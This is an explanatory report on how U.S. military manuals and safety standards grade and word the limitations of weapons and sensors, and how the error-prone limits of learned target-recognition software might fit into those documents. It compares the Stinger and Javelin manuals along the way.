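# Limitations, Warnings and Cautions in Weapon Tactics Manuals and the Limits of Learned Target Recognizers

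## What are weapon tactics manuals, and where do they state what a weapon cannot do?

A weapon tactics manual is an armed force's official document on how its crews should use a weapon in combat. Related technical manuals cover the operation and maintenance of the same equipment, and short memoranda and bulletins provide updates between editions. These documents state the weapon's limitations, which are restrictions on its use, such as a maximum speed with a certain bomb under the wing or a combination of weapons that the aircraft may not carry. Their publishers mark the most serious points as warnings (danger to people), cautions (danger to equipment) and notes (emphasis).

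Most of these limitations concern metal, fuel and explosives. An engineer can measure how long a fuze takes to arm, and the figure holds until someone changes the fuze. The limits of target-recognition software change with the weather, with what else is in the area and each time the software is retrained. Armed forces that field such software have to record its limits in their existing documents. The choice of document determines who writes the limit, who may change it and whether a crew must obey it.

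### What a target recognizer does

A target recognizer is software that assigns sensor data to a class such as tank, truck or mine. The data may be a camera picture, a heat image, a radar return or a sonar echo. In older recognizers, engineers wrote the rules or stored the reference patterns themselves. Developers fit a learned recognizer to example data, and retraining it produces a new model version with different errors.

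Detecting, classifying and identifying an object are separate tasks. Detecting it means noticing that something stands out from the background, classifying it means assigning it to a kind, and identifying it means establishing which particular thing it is, or whose. Suppose a drone's heat camera detects a warm shape at the edge of a wood, and the recognizer classifies it as a tank. Someone still has to establish whether the tank belongs to the enemy column the commander wants to attack or to an allied unit that drives the same model.

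The meanings of "classify" and "identify" vary between services. Mine hunters classify a sonar contact when they judge it mine-like, and identify it only when a diver or a camera confirms that it is a mine. A target recognizer classifies targets. A manual writer who tells the crew that it identifies them overstates what the software does, because even software that can tell one model of tank from another has not established whose tank it is.

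### The documents, and who writes them

The clearest public account of who writes which manuals is a U.S. Navy instruction, *Aviation-Series Naval Tactics, Techniques and Procedures Manuals*. The Chief of Naval Operations issued it in November 2008 to set out how the service manages its tactical and technical publications for aircraft. A revision with the same title, numbered 3510.15B, replaced it in June 2018, so the offices and publication numbers given below are those of 2008 and some may have changed.

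The U.S. Navy issues a flight manual for each type of aircraft or drone through a program called NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization). Under a Navy specification for these publications, a flight manual contains standard procedures, training requirements and technical data, but not tactical doctrine. It is normally unclassified.

The Naval Aviation Technical Information Product (NATIP) accompanies the NATOPS flight manual and holds the technical data and limitations that crews need to use the aircraft's weapons and mission systems. Both documents are part of the flight clearance, the formal permission to fly an aircraft in a stated configuration within stated limits. On a web page archived in 2004, the U.S. Navy explained that NATOPS and NATIP together make up a platform's permanent clearance, and called the NATIP's information and limitations "the foundation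 for the tactics".

Engineers at Naval Air Systems Command write the NATIP and answer for its accuracy. The 2008 instruction gives them a list of mandatory contents for each type of aircraft, wherever an item applies:

- the authorized weapon configurations and loadings
- limits on carrying each store and on releasing it safely
- fuze arming times, and the longest string of bombs that a crew may release in one pass
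- the minimum release altitudes that keep the aircraft clear of fragments, terrain and ricochets
- "weapon and mission systems limitations", with descriptions of the systems

A recognizer's limits would most naturally go under the last item, but they fit only loosely. The Navy classed the whole list as safety-of-flight information, and a recognizer that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher does not endanger the aircraft that carries it. The engineers must also supply "weapon systems employment data", which could plausibly include error rates, but the Navy did not specify what such data must cover.

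Tacticians then build on the engineers' text. The Navy's tactics manuals for aircraft form the AIR NTTP (Naval Tactics, Techniques and Procedures) series. They draw on lessons learned, operational evaluations, exercises and threat analysis, and experts from fleet squadrons decide at conferences what goes into each volume. The instruction makes the NATIP their primary technical reference and requires the managers of the two programs to coordinate so that neither publication duplicates the other. If the NATIP gives the time a bomb needs to arm, tacticians use it to work out how low and how fast a crew can attack. Similarly, the engineers would state how a recognizer performs, and the tacticians would decide when a crew should trust it and when to look again with another sensor. If the NATIP describes the recognizer but omits how often it errs and under what conditions, the tacticians have to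 find that out for themselves.

The numbering of the 2008 scheme keeps the two kinds of text apart:

| Number | Publication | Who answers for the content |
|---|---|---|
| NTRP 3-22.2 | NATIP, classified | Naval Air Systems Command |
| NTRP 3-22.4 | NATIP, unclassified | Naval Air Systems Command |
| NTTP 3-22.1 | Tactics manual, classified | The command assigned to the volume |
| NTTP 3-22.3 | Tactics manual, unclassified | The command assigned to the volume |
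| NTTP 3-22.5 | Tactical pocket guide | The command assigned to the volume |
| NTTP 3-22.7 | Tactics manual, classified and non-releasable | The command assigned to the volume |

The pocket guide is small enough for a crew to carry, and the Navy exempted it from a plan to end paper distribution of the other volumes. Crews also get limits from mission-planning software, which takes its figures from the NATIP and the other clearances. The airworthiness office must approve any such program before crews can use it in place of the NATIP.

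New equipment often arrives before its manual. The Navy's operational test force writes Operational Tactics Guides in a format consistent with the NATIP and the tactics manuals, whose writers later expand on the guides. The Navy can also issue new tactics before or outside a full manual in a tactical memorandum, or TACMEMO. A new recognizer's first tactical text would probably be one of these interim documents, written when its users know least about it.

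The Air Force has its own tactics manuals, the AFTTP 3-1 and 3-3 series (Air Force Tactics, Techniques and Procedures), and updates them with bulletins between rewrites. *Tactics Development Program* (2016), an instruction from Air Force Space Command, the Space Force's predecessor, lists "system specific capabilities and limitations" among the subjects of such documents. An Air Force crew may therefore find a limitation in the tactics manual as well as in the technical orders, the service's technical manuals. Britain's counterpart to the flight clearance is the Release to Service, which authorizes a type of military aircraft for service flying and sets the limits within which crews may fly it.

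### Which text binds the crew

These documents differ in how binding they are as well as in subject. Air Force Space Command described tactics, techniques and procedures as "authoritative but not directive". A crew should know them but may depart from them if it has a reason. Technical orders, standard operating procedures and checklists are directive, and a crew must follow them.

The same action can appear in both kinds of text. In the command's example, an enemy threatens a satellite with an anti-satellite weapon. The tactic is to evade the weapon. Changing the satellite's altitude is one technique for doing so, and changing its orbital inclination is another. The procedure is to calculate the maneuver, carry it out and then check the satellite's health, in that order. As tactics, none of these are binding on the operators, but if a checklist covers one of the steps, they must carry out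 that step as written.

The choice of document affects how much discretion a crew has in using a recognizer. If testers found that a drone's recognizer often labeled farm tractors as armored vehicles at ranges beyond three kilometers, a technical order could prohibit automatic recognition beyond that range. A crew that broke the rule would be at fault regardless of what it hit, and only the authority behind the technical order could relax the rule. A tactics manual would instead advise crews to confirm distant contacts with a second sensor near farms, and a crew over empty desert could reasonably set that advice aside.

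Each placement has a drawback. The prohibition keeps a crew in the desert from using the recognizer, which would be useful there because there are no tractors for it to mislabel. Over farmland, the advice does little to restrain a tired crew that wants the label to be true. Putting the bare error rate into the binding document does not solve the problem either, because an error rate does not tell a crew what to do. Someone must first turn it into an instruction by deciding how many mislabeled tractors are too many, and the division of labor between engineers and tacticians leaves it unclear whose decision that is.

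Anyone may submit a tactic improvement proposal to Air Force Space Command's program, and the Air Force may incorporate an approved tactic into a technical order or checklist, where it becomes binding. However, the program cannot change a technical order and does not cover software changes. An operator who discovers the tractor problem in the field can use the program to propose a workaround for the recognizer, but has to go through other channels to get the binding text corrected or the recognizer retrained.

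### What Directive 3000.09 adds

When a recognizer is part of a weapon, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, also applies. It sets American policy for weapons with autonomous functions. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A recognizer that only points out possible targets for an operator to choose from belongs in the semi-autonomous category.

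The directive covers both categories. It requires the military departments to establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions, including anything an adversary may do to disrupt it. The departments must also certify that operators have received this training. Before an autonomous weapon that needs approval from senior officials is fielded, those officials must verify that adequate training, tactics and doctrine are available and that operators and commanders use them to understand the system's limits.

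The department's directive sets no format for stating a limitation, does not require manuals to give error rates, and has no rule on whether a limitation belongs in a technical manual or a tactics manual. A service could comply with a table of error rates, a paragraph of advice or an hour of classroom instruction.

Commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and tactics. This requirement gives some binding force to a limit in a tactics manual, which on its own would be authoritative but not binding. How much force it gives is open to argument, because acting consistently with advice that leaves room for judgment may well include departing from it for good reason.

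The department relies on tactics to make up for what some homing munitions cannot distinguish. These munitions lock on to a target only after launch, when no operator can choose between one tank and another. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the probability that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The seeker does not have to distinguish the selected tank from others if the crew has chosen a time and place when no other tank is within reach. The classification therefore depends on tactical text that crews may depart from.

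A learned recognizer makes this arrangement harder to maintain. The department's glossary excludes a general class of targets, and even a particular model of tank, from the meaning of "specific target group", but a recognizer identifies targets by class or model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, published in July 2026, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The present definitions leave unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The recognizer cannot resolve this because it can identify an object as a tank but cannot tell whether it came from that formation.

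The directive has two gaps that affect recognizers. First, it does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so a recognizer on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, or in an intelligence analyst's software, appears to fall outside it even when someone uses its labels to direct fire. Any warnings about that recognizer's limits would have to come from the ordinary manuals. Second, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ substantially enough from those the officials approved to fall outside the scope of the approval. The department gives no measure of "substantially", so a retrained model might or might not need a new review.

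The directive described here dates from January 2023 and is due to be updated. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that he signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and gives the deadline as 3 September. The update was still pending when Just Security published its article in late July. It is unclear whether the Secretary met the deadline, and a new version could change any of the requirements above.

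### What the public can read

Many tactics manuals are classified, and so are the parts of the NATIP that cover the more sensitive aspects of weapon performance. Unclassified volumes can also be hard to get. In 2008 the Navy planned to distribute its manuals mainly over restricted military networks, whatever their classification. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unclassified but unreleased April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure for deciding what American forces fire at. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

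An outsider therefore cannot know whether a current tactics manual covers the limits of a learned recognizer in service, how it words them, or whether it gives error rates. The lack of a public example is weak evidence either way. Officials have released a good part of the rules for writing manuals, along with complete manuals for older equipment, and these show the format that an entry on a recognizer would have to fit.

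## How is a warning graded and worded, and what may be left to it?

American military manuals grade marked text by what could happen if the reader ignores it. The *Safety Summary* in the U.S. Navy's diving manual gives typical definitions. A warning marks any point about operating or maintaining the equipment that "could result in injury to or death of personnel" if the reader does not follow it strictly. A caution has the same form, but the consequences are damage to equipment, "loss of mission effectiveness" or a long-term health hazard. A note highlights something essential, and its definition includes no harm.

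Other manuals define the two terms differently. *Introduction to NATOPS & T-45A Configuration* (2003), a Navy training guide for a jet trainer, uses cautions only for damage to equipment. Its definition of a warning covers anything that may result in injury or death, without the word "personnel". Both differences affect how a manual writer would grade a recognizer's mistakes.

Readers who have worked with industrial machinery may have learned another scale. *Safety signal words*, from a manual by the equipment manufacturer Atlas Copco, uses "danger" for a hazard that will kill or seriously injure someone who does not avoid it, and "warning" for one that could. It uses "caution" for minor or moderate injury and "notice" for damage that hurts nobody. A mechanic who moves from a factory to a flight line has to relearn "caution", which on the flight line usually refers to a risk to the machine.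 Experiments can test whether readers keep such words apart.

### Shall, should, may and will

The grade shows how bad the consequence could be, and a separate set of words shows how binding the text is. In its diving manual, the U.S. Navy uses "shall" only for mandatory procedures, "should" for recommended ones, and "may" and "need not" for discretionary ones. "Will" indicates the future and never a requirement.

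Suppose a writer wants crews to check a distant contact with a second sensor. "The crew shall confirm the contact" is a rule, and "the crew should confirm the contact" is a recommendation. Under the Navy's convention, "the crew will confirm the contact" only predicts what the crew is going to do, though it sounds like an order to most civilians. Many instructions contain none of these words, because the drafting rules for technical manuals call for plain imperatives in procedures, such as "remove the cover".

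How severe a hazard is graded and how strongly the text obliges the reader can vary independently. A writer can put "should" under the heading WARNING, which only recommends a precaution even though the hazard could kill someone. A tactics manual does not become directive by using "shall", so the word presumably binds less firmly in an Air Force tactics manual than in a technical order.

### How writers build the text

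MIL-STD-38784 sets the general format rules for American technical manuals. The active version is Revision B, the Department of Defense's *General Style and Format Requirements for Technical Manuals* (2020). Some of the details here are from the period of Revision A (2011) and may have changed.

*MIL-DTL-23618H(AS)*, a specification for naval aviation manuals, requires marked text to be concise and to emphasize only important and critical instructions. When several grades apply to the same passage, the warning comes first, then the caution, then the note. Marked text must not contain procedural steps, which belong in the procedure. The general rules also require a warning or caution to state the hazard and its result, or the reason for the instruction, unless these are obvious. Writers may phrase it as something to do or something to avoid. They place it before the step it applies to, so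 that a mechanic, for example, reads about high voltage before opening the panel.

A sample warning in a textbook published by Macmillan has most of these parts. It gives the signal word (WARNING), the consequence ("to prevent serious injury to your arms and hands"), the action (making sure that the arm restraints are in place) and the time for it (before operating the machine). It does not name the hazard. A reader can guess that some moving part would catch an unrestrained arm, but a military editor would have to decide whether that is obvious enough to leave out. If fitting the restraints took several steps, the editor would also move those steps into the procedure and keep only the reason for them in the warning.

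The textbook's sample caution, which is shorter, tells the reader not to put nonrechargeable batteries in a charging unit because "they could damage the charging unit". This one sentence contains a prohibited action and its result, and the reader can comply by checking the battery's label. A warning about the lowest safe altitude for releasing a bomb would work the same way, because the crew can read the altitude from an instrument. It is much less clear what a crew would check to comply with a warning about a recognizer.

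Many manuals also gather their safety text at the front. Under *MIL-STD-38784A*, every technical manual that contains warnings or cautions must have a safety summary with general precautions, and the writer must not repeat those precautions in the body. What counts as general depends on the reader's ordinary work. The precaution that a soldering iron is hot belongs only in the summary of an electronics manual, but in a propeller manual, whose readers may seldom solder, it belongs in the text next to the soldering instructions. The diving manual's summary instead lists every specific warning and caution in the book by page number. The U.S. Navy leaves it to the commanding officer or another authority to issue orders for situations that the precautions do not cover.

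The soldering rule suggests where a manual should state a recognizer's limits. Crews probably expect a heat camera to perform worse in fog, so a general precaution may be enough for that. They have no reason to expect that the software confuses one make of tractor with an armored vehicle, so a writer following the same logic would state that limit next to the procedure for engaging vehicles.

### The grade leaves out probability

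Neither textbook sample indicates how often the harm occurs, and under the military definitions frequency would not change the grade. A hazard gets the heading WARNING if ignoring the text "could" or "may" lead to injury or death, so one that would kill someone on every tenth flight is graded the same as one that would kill someone once in the life of the fleet.

Engineers who assess the same hazards do count probability. Their method is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited by its number, MIL-STD-882E. It defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if the worst result is, for example, a permanent partial disability or a loss of between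 $1 million and $10 million, and the marginal and negligible categories cover smaller harms. The standard then combines severity with probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
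| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone ranges from high to medium risk, depending on how likely it is. That variation is lost when a writer turns the engineers' assessment into a warning.

There is a good argument for leaving the odds out of a warning. A mechanic about to touch a live terminal needs to keep his hand away, and knowing the odds would not change what he should do. The argument is weaker when following the warning has drawbacks. Checking every contact with a second sensor takes time, during which the target may move or shoot. A crew deciding whether the check is worth the delay would want to know whether the recognizer is wrong once in ten times or once in ten thousand.

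The Department of Defense also describes each probability level in two ways, for a single item and for a whole fleet. A mishap rated "remote" is unlikely in the life of one item but can reasonably be expected to happen somewhere in the fleet. If each of 1,000 drones has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a fatal misidentification during its service life, an individual crew will almost certainly never see one, but the expected number across the fleet is one. If the drones all carry the same model version, the errors may also cluster, because copies of the same software are likely to misidentify the same object under the same conditions. A fleet commander and a drone crew could therefore reasonably give the same warning different weight.

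Nuclear weapons are a partial exception to grading by consequence. The format rules provide a special symbol for procedures on which nuclear safety depends, and manuals explain that crews must follow the marked steps exactly as written. This explanation appears under the heading CAUTION, which is not the highest grade, even though the worst outcome could hardly be more serious. The symbol does show that the services added a mark where they found the three grades insufficient.

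### Which grade would a misidentification get?

These definitions are meant mainly to protect the people who handle the equipment. The clearest case is *MIL-PRF-63012B*, a specification for the instructions that depots follow when they overhaul equipment. It calls for a warning where a procedure may injure or kill the person carrying it out, "not the person who will use the equipment when it is issued". The risk that a mechanic assembles a part wrongly and so kills a soldier six months later therefore does not call for a warning. The specification covers only depot work, not manuals for weapon crews, but it is evidence that a military warning need not cover everyone whom a mistake could kill.

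A misidentification usually harms someone other than the reader. The table applies the two Navy definitions to some possible results, with the engineers' severity category for comparison. The prices are invented, and the last column applies only if the result counts as a mishap.

| Result of the wrong label | U.S. Navy diving manual | *Introduction to NATOPS & T-45A Configuration* | Severity in the system-safety standard |
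|---|---|---|---|
| The crew kills a friendly soldier | Warning | Warning | Catastrophic |
| The crew kills a civilian | Unclear: is a civilian "personnel"? | Warning | Catastrophic |
| The crew destroys an empty friendly truck worth $200,000 | Caution | Caution | Marginal |
| The crew destroys an empty civilian bus worth $200,000 | Caution, at least for lost mission effectiveness | Unclear: is a bus "equipment"? | Marginal |
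| The crew fires a $50,000 missile at a rock | Caution, for lost mission effectiveness | Probably a note | Negligible, if a spent missile counts as a loss |

A friendly soldier counts as personnel on any ordinary reading, but a civilian may not. In military usage "personnel" often means people who belong to the force or work for it. A writer who reads it that way could cover a bystander's death only with a caution for lost mission effectiveness, yet would have to print a warning if the victim were a friendly soldier. The training guide's wording avoids this odd result by not specifying who is hurt.

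Missed targets are hard to grade because the writer usually cannot know what the consequence will be. If a recognizer fails to label a missile launcher and the launcher then shoots down the aircraft, the consequence is death, and the limitation would deserve a warning. If the launcher only escapes, the limitation would get a caution under the diving manual's definition. Grading by the worst plausible case would put almost every limitation of a recognizer under WARNING, and the heading would no longer separate serious limitations from trivial ones.

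The system-safety standard is clearer than the manuals about whose death counts. The Department of Defense requires engineers to consider potential harm to "the public" as well as to personnel, and the severity table refers to death without specifying whose. However, the standard defines a mishap as an event that results in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. A crew that fires at a bus mislabeled as a missile launcher intends to destroy the vehicle but not to kill the passengers. The more natural reading is that their deaths are unintentional and therefore a mishap, but someone could argue that the weapon worked as designed and that the mistake was a targeting error outside the scope of system safety.

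A September 2023 change to the standard added civilian harm to the text but did not settle this question. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that Change 1 defined civilian harm to cover deaths and injuries of civilians and damage to civilian objects from military operations. It also added requirements on civilian harm to the examples of what a program must identify and document. The Pentagon's action plan on civilian harm had asked for weapon features that help reduce such harm, such as a way to abort an attack after launch or to scale the explosive yield. These features can limit the damage after a target is mislabeled, but they do not make the label more accurate. The plan covers target misidentification under a separate objective, which was not the source of the change. Hales does not list the definition of a mishap among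 the altered passages.

Treating a possible civilian death as grounds for a warning is the better choice. It fits the training guide's definition and the engineers' severity table, and it does not make the grade depend on the victim's employer. Some definitions permit this choice but do not require it.

### Design first, written warnings last

Whatever its grade, a warning in a manual ranks low among the ways of dealing with a hazard. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of measure in decreasing order of effectiveness, and engineers should move down the list only when the measures above are not feasible or not sufficient. For a drone whose recognizer labels tractors as armored vehicles beyond three kilometers, the list might look like this:

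1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design. The developer drops automatic recognition, and operators judge the picture themselves. This removes the software's errors, although the operators will make their own.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe. The developer fits a sharper camera or retrains the recognizer with more pictures of tractors.
3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the chain of events. The software withholds the label "armored vehicle" beyond three kilometers.
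4. Add a warning device. The display alerts the operator when a labeled object is too far away.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The manual warns crews about tractors, and instructors show them examples.

The warning device in the fourth measure is part of the equipment and alerts the crew when the danger is present. A printed warning belongs to the fifth measure, and the crew has to remember it at the right moment.

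The standard advises against relying on the fifth group alone for hazards whose severity is catastrophic or critical. A single death is enough for the catastrophic category, so this advice covers any recognizer whose mistakes could kill someone, however rare those mistakes are. The standard's wording, that such reliance "should be avoided", is weaker than a prohibition. A program short of time or money could still field the drone with only a paragraph in the manual if the responsible authority accepted the risk.

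A printed warning can support a lower probability level for a mishap, but not the level "eliminated". Engineers may use that level only when the hazard is no longer present, and according to the Department of Defense no amount of doctrine, training, warning or caution can achieve that. They must also validate the effectiveness of every measure they select, so a program that lowers a hazard from occasional to remote because of a new warning needs some evidence that crews act on the warning.

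*MIL-STD-882C* (1993) already used this ranking, with design first, then safety devices, then warning devices, and procedures and training last. The current version of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. Change 1 appears to have left this ranking unchanged, since Hales does not list it among the amended passages. The current version may soon be replaced. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A revision F was to follow if the responsible working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

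### The risk that remains

People who write warnings can fairly reply that some risk remains after every design change. A sharper camera and a better training set will reduce the number of mislabeled tractors, but probably not to zero. A recognizer that never labels anything beyond three kilometers may be useless for the mission. The crew is then better off with a warning about the remaining risk.

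The standard allows for this. Its goal for a hazard that engineers cannot eliminate is the lowest acceptable level of risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority will accept without further measures. That definition is somewhat circular, so the protection lies mostly in the procedure. The Department of Defense requires the authority to accept the risk formally before people are exposed to a known hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree beforehand.

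The program has to record all this in a hazard tracking system. The entry for each hazard includes the possible mishap, the initial and target levels of risk, the measures considered and chosen, the evidence that they worked, and the acceptance of the risk. An entry for the tractor problem would contain much that a short warning leaves out, including the probability. The contractor and the government have access to the system, but the rules on accepting risk do not require anyone to tell the crew the probability.

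The acceptance can also go out of date. If mishap reports or user feedback show that a risk is higher or lower than the authority believed, the authority must accept the revised risk. For a recognizer, this depends on someone noticing the error. A crew that fires at a distant vehicle and flies home may never learn that it was a tractor, and then neither the record nor the warning will change.

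## How have manuals stated the limits of earlier sensors and recognizers?

Armed forces described the limits of their sensors to crews long before learned recognizers existed. Released manuals for two American shoulder-fired missiles, Stinger and Javelin, mostly describe these limits in plain text, giving figures for the equipment but not for how often it misleads the crew. Naval mine hunters, by contrast, look up how likely a sonar is to find a mine on a given kind of seabed and plan the search from that figure.

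### What "unknown" means to a Stinger team

Stinger is an anti-aircraft missile that homes on heat. Its team has a gunner and a chief, and the chief normally decides whether to fire. Before firing, the gunner can query the aircraft with a radio device called an interrogator. If the aircraft carries a suitable transponder, the transponder replies automatically in code, and the gunner hears the result as a tone.

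*Short Range Air Defense*, a chapter of an Army reference on air-defense weapons, states that the device does not identify hostile aircraft. Its tone can mean only a true friend, a possible friend or an unknown aircraft. The device gives the "unknown" tone after a wrong reply or no reply, so an enemy bomber, a light aircraft without a transponder and an allied jet using the wrong code could all sound the same to the gunner.

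The designers gave the gunner a way to tell an unanswered query from a broken device. According to *FM 44-46*, another Army air-defense manual, if the gunner hears no tone at all, the interrogator is defective or not connected to the weapon. When a recognizer simply leaves an object unlabeled, its crew cannot tell whether it failed to identify the object or is broken.

A team's response to an unknown aircraft depends on the order in force. Under "weapons tight" it may engage only aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it engages any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defense or on a formal order.

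*Aircraft Detection*, a chapter of the Army's Stinger manual, lets the chief treat an improper reply as a "first assumption of hostility", but he must then find at least one more sign of hostility by looking at the aircraft. A note directly underneath removes this visual check under weapons free, when gunners "will engage" aircraft that respond improperly unless their headquarters has restricted them. The check protects friendly pilots with broken transponders, but its removal appears under the lowest of the three headings.

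The U.S. Marine Corps' *Low Altitude Air Defense (LAAD) Gunner's Handbook* (2011) teaches the same distinction through illustrated cases, each with an action and a reason. In one, a low, fast aircraft returns an unknown tone under weapons tight. The gunner tracks it without firing, and may engage once it comes close enough for the team to recognize a MiG-23 with enemy markings. In another, the tone is again unknown, but the order is weapons free. The team keeps trying to identify the jet by eye during the firing sequence, and fires if it still cannot identify the jet as friendly. A team has roughly 5 to 15 seconds to identify a fast jet.

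These cases are more useful than a bare definition of "unknown" because they connect the sensor's output to a decision, but they omit how often friendly aircraft return an unknown tone. A commander choosing between weapons tight and weapons free would presumably want that figure, since the choice involves deciding how much to rely on the tone.

The Marine Corps does adjust the rules to a condition that everyone can observe, whether it is day or night. Around an airfield, a team that loses contact with its section leader reverts to weapons tight by day and weapons hold by night. The handbook doesn't explain the difference, but the reason is probably that the team must then rely on its own eyesight. The U.S. Army acknowledges in the first chapter of its Stinger manual that in darkness and bad weather, operations are "somewhat restricted" by the gunner's ability to see and identify the target.

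### The same limit as a warning and as plain text

A damaged friendly aircraft can look hostile. It may trail smoke, or stray into a prohibited area because its navigation has failed. A Stinger team may treat either as a sign that an aircraft is an enemy.

The U.S. Marine Corps prints this point under the heading WARNING. The Army's *Aircraft Detection* words the point about straying aircraft almost identically, but prints it as ordinary text under "Additional Considerations". A service can therefore print a warning about misidentification even when the person in danger is a pilot and not the reader, but it doesn't have to. The Marine handbook also has a warning against naming map quadrants red, yellow or white, because those colors denote levels of air-raid alert. The handbook evidently uses the heading for dangerous confusions as well as for hazards such as exhaust and explosives.

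Neither version gives the team a way to tell a damaged friend from an attacker. The Marines write that "care should be exercised". The Army asks for "extreme care" when a team judges an aircraft hostile by its speed or altitude, because both are hard to estimate from the ground. Neither the gunner nor anyone reviewing his decision afterward can check whether he was careful enough.

Range is also hard to judge by eye, but the U.S. Marine Corps handles this problem much better. For a jet flying toward or away from him, the gunner compares the width of its image with a ring in his sight. For a jet crossing in front of him, he holds the weapon still and counts the seconds the nose takes to move between two fixed points. If it takes longer than the permitted time, the jet is too far away and he must not fire. The ring sizes and times are classified, but the method is public. It converts the missile's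 range and the likely speed of jets into a measurement that a frightened person can make in a few seconds.

The Army also tells Stinger teams that recognizing an aircraft's type is "by no means conclusive". Its example is the French-built Mirage III/V, which was in service in 23 countries.

The missile itself contains a simple automatic recognizer. One version, the RMP (reprogrammable microprocessor) Stinger, compares infrared and ultraviolet signals to separate aircraft from decoy flares and background clutter. *Short Range Air Defense* says that the missile discriminates effectively, "thereby preventing false engagements", but the chapter gives no conditions or error rate. The Army can change the missile's software to meet new threats without new hardware, and the same claim applies to whatever software is loaded.

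The larger Patriot air-defense system sorts aircraft into more identities, including true friend, assumed friend and special friend. Patriot batteries still shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003. In 1991, a software timing error had kept a battery from engaging a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

### Thermal crossover and the Javelin gunner

Javelin is an anti-tank missile. Its gunner looks through a launch unit with a daylight sight and a heat-sensing night sight, and the missile has its own heat-sensing seeker. The U.S. Army's *Javelin* (2013), a training circular, has a chapter on tactics with lists headed "Limitations". No entry in those lists is marked as a warning or a caution.

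Several entries in the list give figures. The sight cannot distinguish targets beyond 2,000 meters, the night sight needs 2.5 to 3.5 minutes to cool before use, and the missile's coolant unit lasts about 4 minutes after the gunner activates it. The entries on the surroundings are vaguer. Heavy fog "reduces the capability of the gunner", but the list does not include how dense the fog must be or how much capability he loses.

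Thermal crossover is the time when a target and its background have nearly the same temperature. An appendix explains that by noon, sunlight has made vehicles and roads hotter than grass and trees, and a river is the coldest thing in view. By midnight the order has roughly reversed, with the river warmest. Around dawn and dusk the temperatures cross, and a parked tank can blend into the field behind it. Javelin needs a difference of at least 1 degree Fahrenheit (about 0.6 degrees Celsius) to show an object against its background.

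A gunner cannot measure the temperature of a distant tank, so the figure is of little direct use to him, but he can tell when it is dawn or dusk and see that his picture has lost contrast. The appendix tells him to adjust contrast and brightness, and says that some part of the target will always differ measurably from the background. An earlier passage in the same appendix is less optimistic, describing periods with few, if any, measurable differences. The tactics chapter only lists the problem, so a gunner who reads nothing else learns that crossover exists but not what to do about it.

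Heat clutter is harder to predict. Sun-warmed rocks can form a pattern much like that of a vehicle, and a burning truck can hide the tank beside it. If adjusting the picture does not help, the gunner must wait for the target to move or for something to change temperature. By day he may still see the target through the daylight sight, but if it is invisible to the night sight, the missile's seeker will not detect it either, and he cannot lock on.

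In all these cases the gunner is likely to notice that something is wrong, because he sees a flat green picture or cannot get a lock. When a recognizer labels a tractor as an armored vehicle, the crew gets a clear label and no sign that it is wrong.

The U.S. Army's circular has a separate chapter on Block 1, an improved version of the launch unit and missile. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has since described a new missile seeker and a lighter launch unit with a modern infrared camera, so the 2013 figures may not fit the newest equipment. Separate chapters can keep versions apart when each version is new hardware that a soldier can recognize by sight.

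### What the infantry texts have in common

The table compares the main limits in the Stinger and Javelin texts.

| Limit | Weapon and form | Can the crew observe the condition? | Number | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" includes aircraft that cannot reply | Stinger: plain text | Yes, by the tone | None | Keep tracking and identify the aircraft before firing |
| An improper reply is only a first sign of hostility | Stinger: plain text and a note | Yes, by the tone and the order in force | None | Look for a second sign, unless under weapons free |
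| A damaged friend may look hostile | Stinger: warning or plain text, depending on the service | Partly | None | Take care and follow the rules of engagement |
| A jet may be out of range | Stinger: plain text with diagrams | Yes, through the sight | Classified | Hold fire |
| Target and background may have the same temperature | Javelin: list and appendix | Yes, by the time of day and the picture | 1 degree Fahrenheit | Adjust contrast and brightness |
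| Heat clutter may hide a target | Javelin: list and appendix | Partly | None | Adjust the picture or wait |
| The night sight needs cooling | Javelin: list | Yes, by an indicator | 2.5 to 3.5 minutes | Use the daylight sight meanwhile |

The public numbers are all times, distances or temperature differences that describe the equipment, and none is an error rate. Only one of these limits carries the heading WARNING, and it does so in the manuals of only one of the two services that state it, so these texts have made little use of the three grades in describing sensing. Most of the remedies are to look again, with the naked eye or a different sight.

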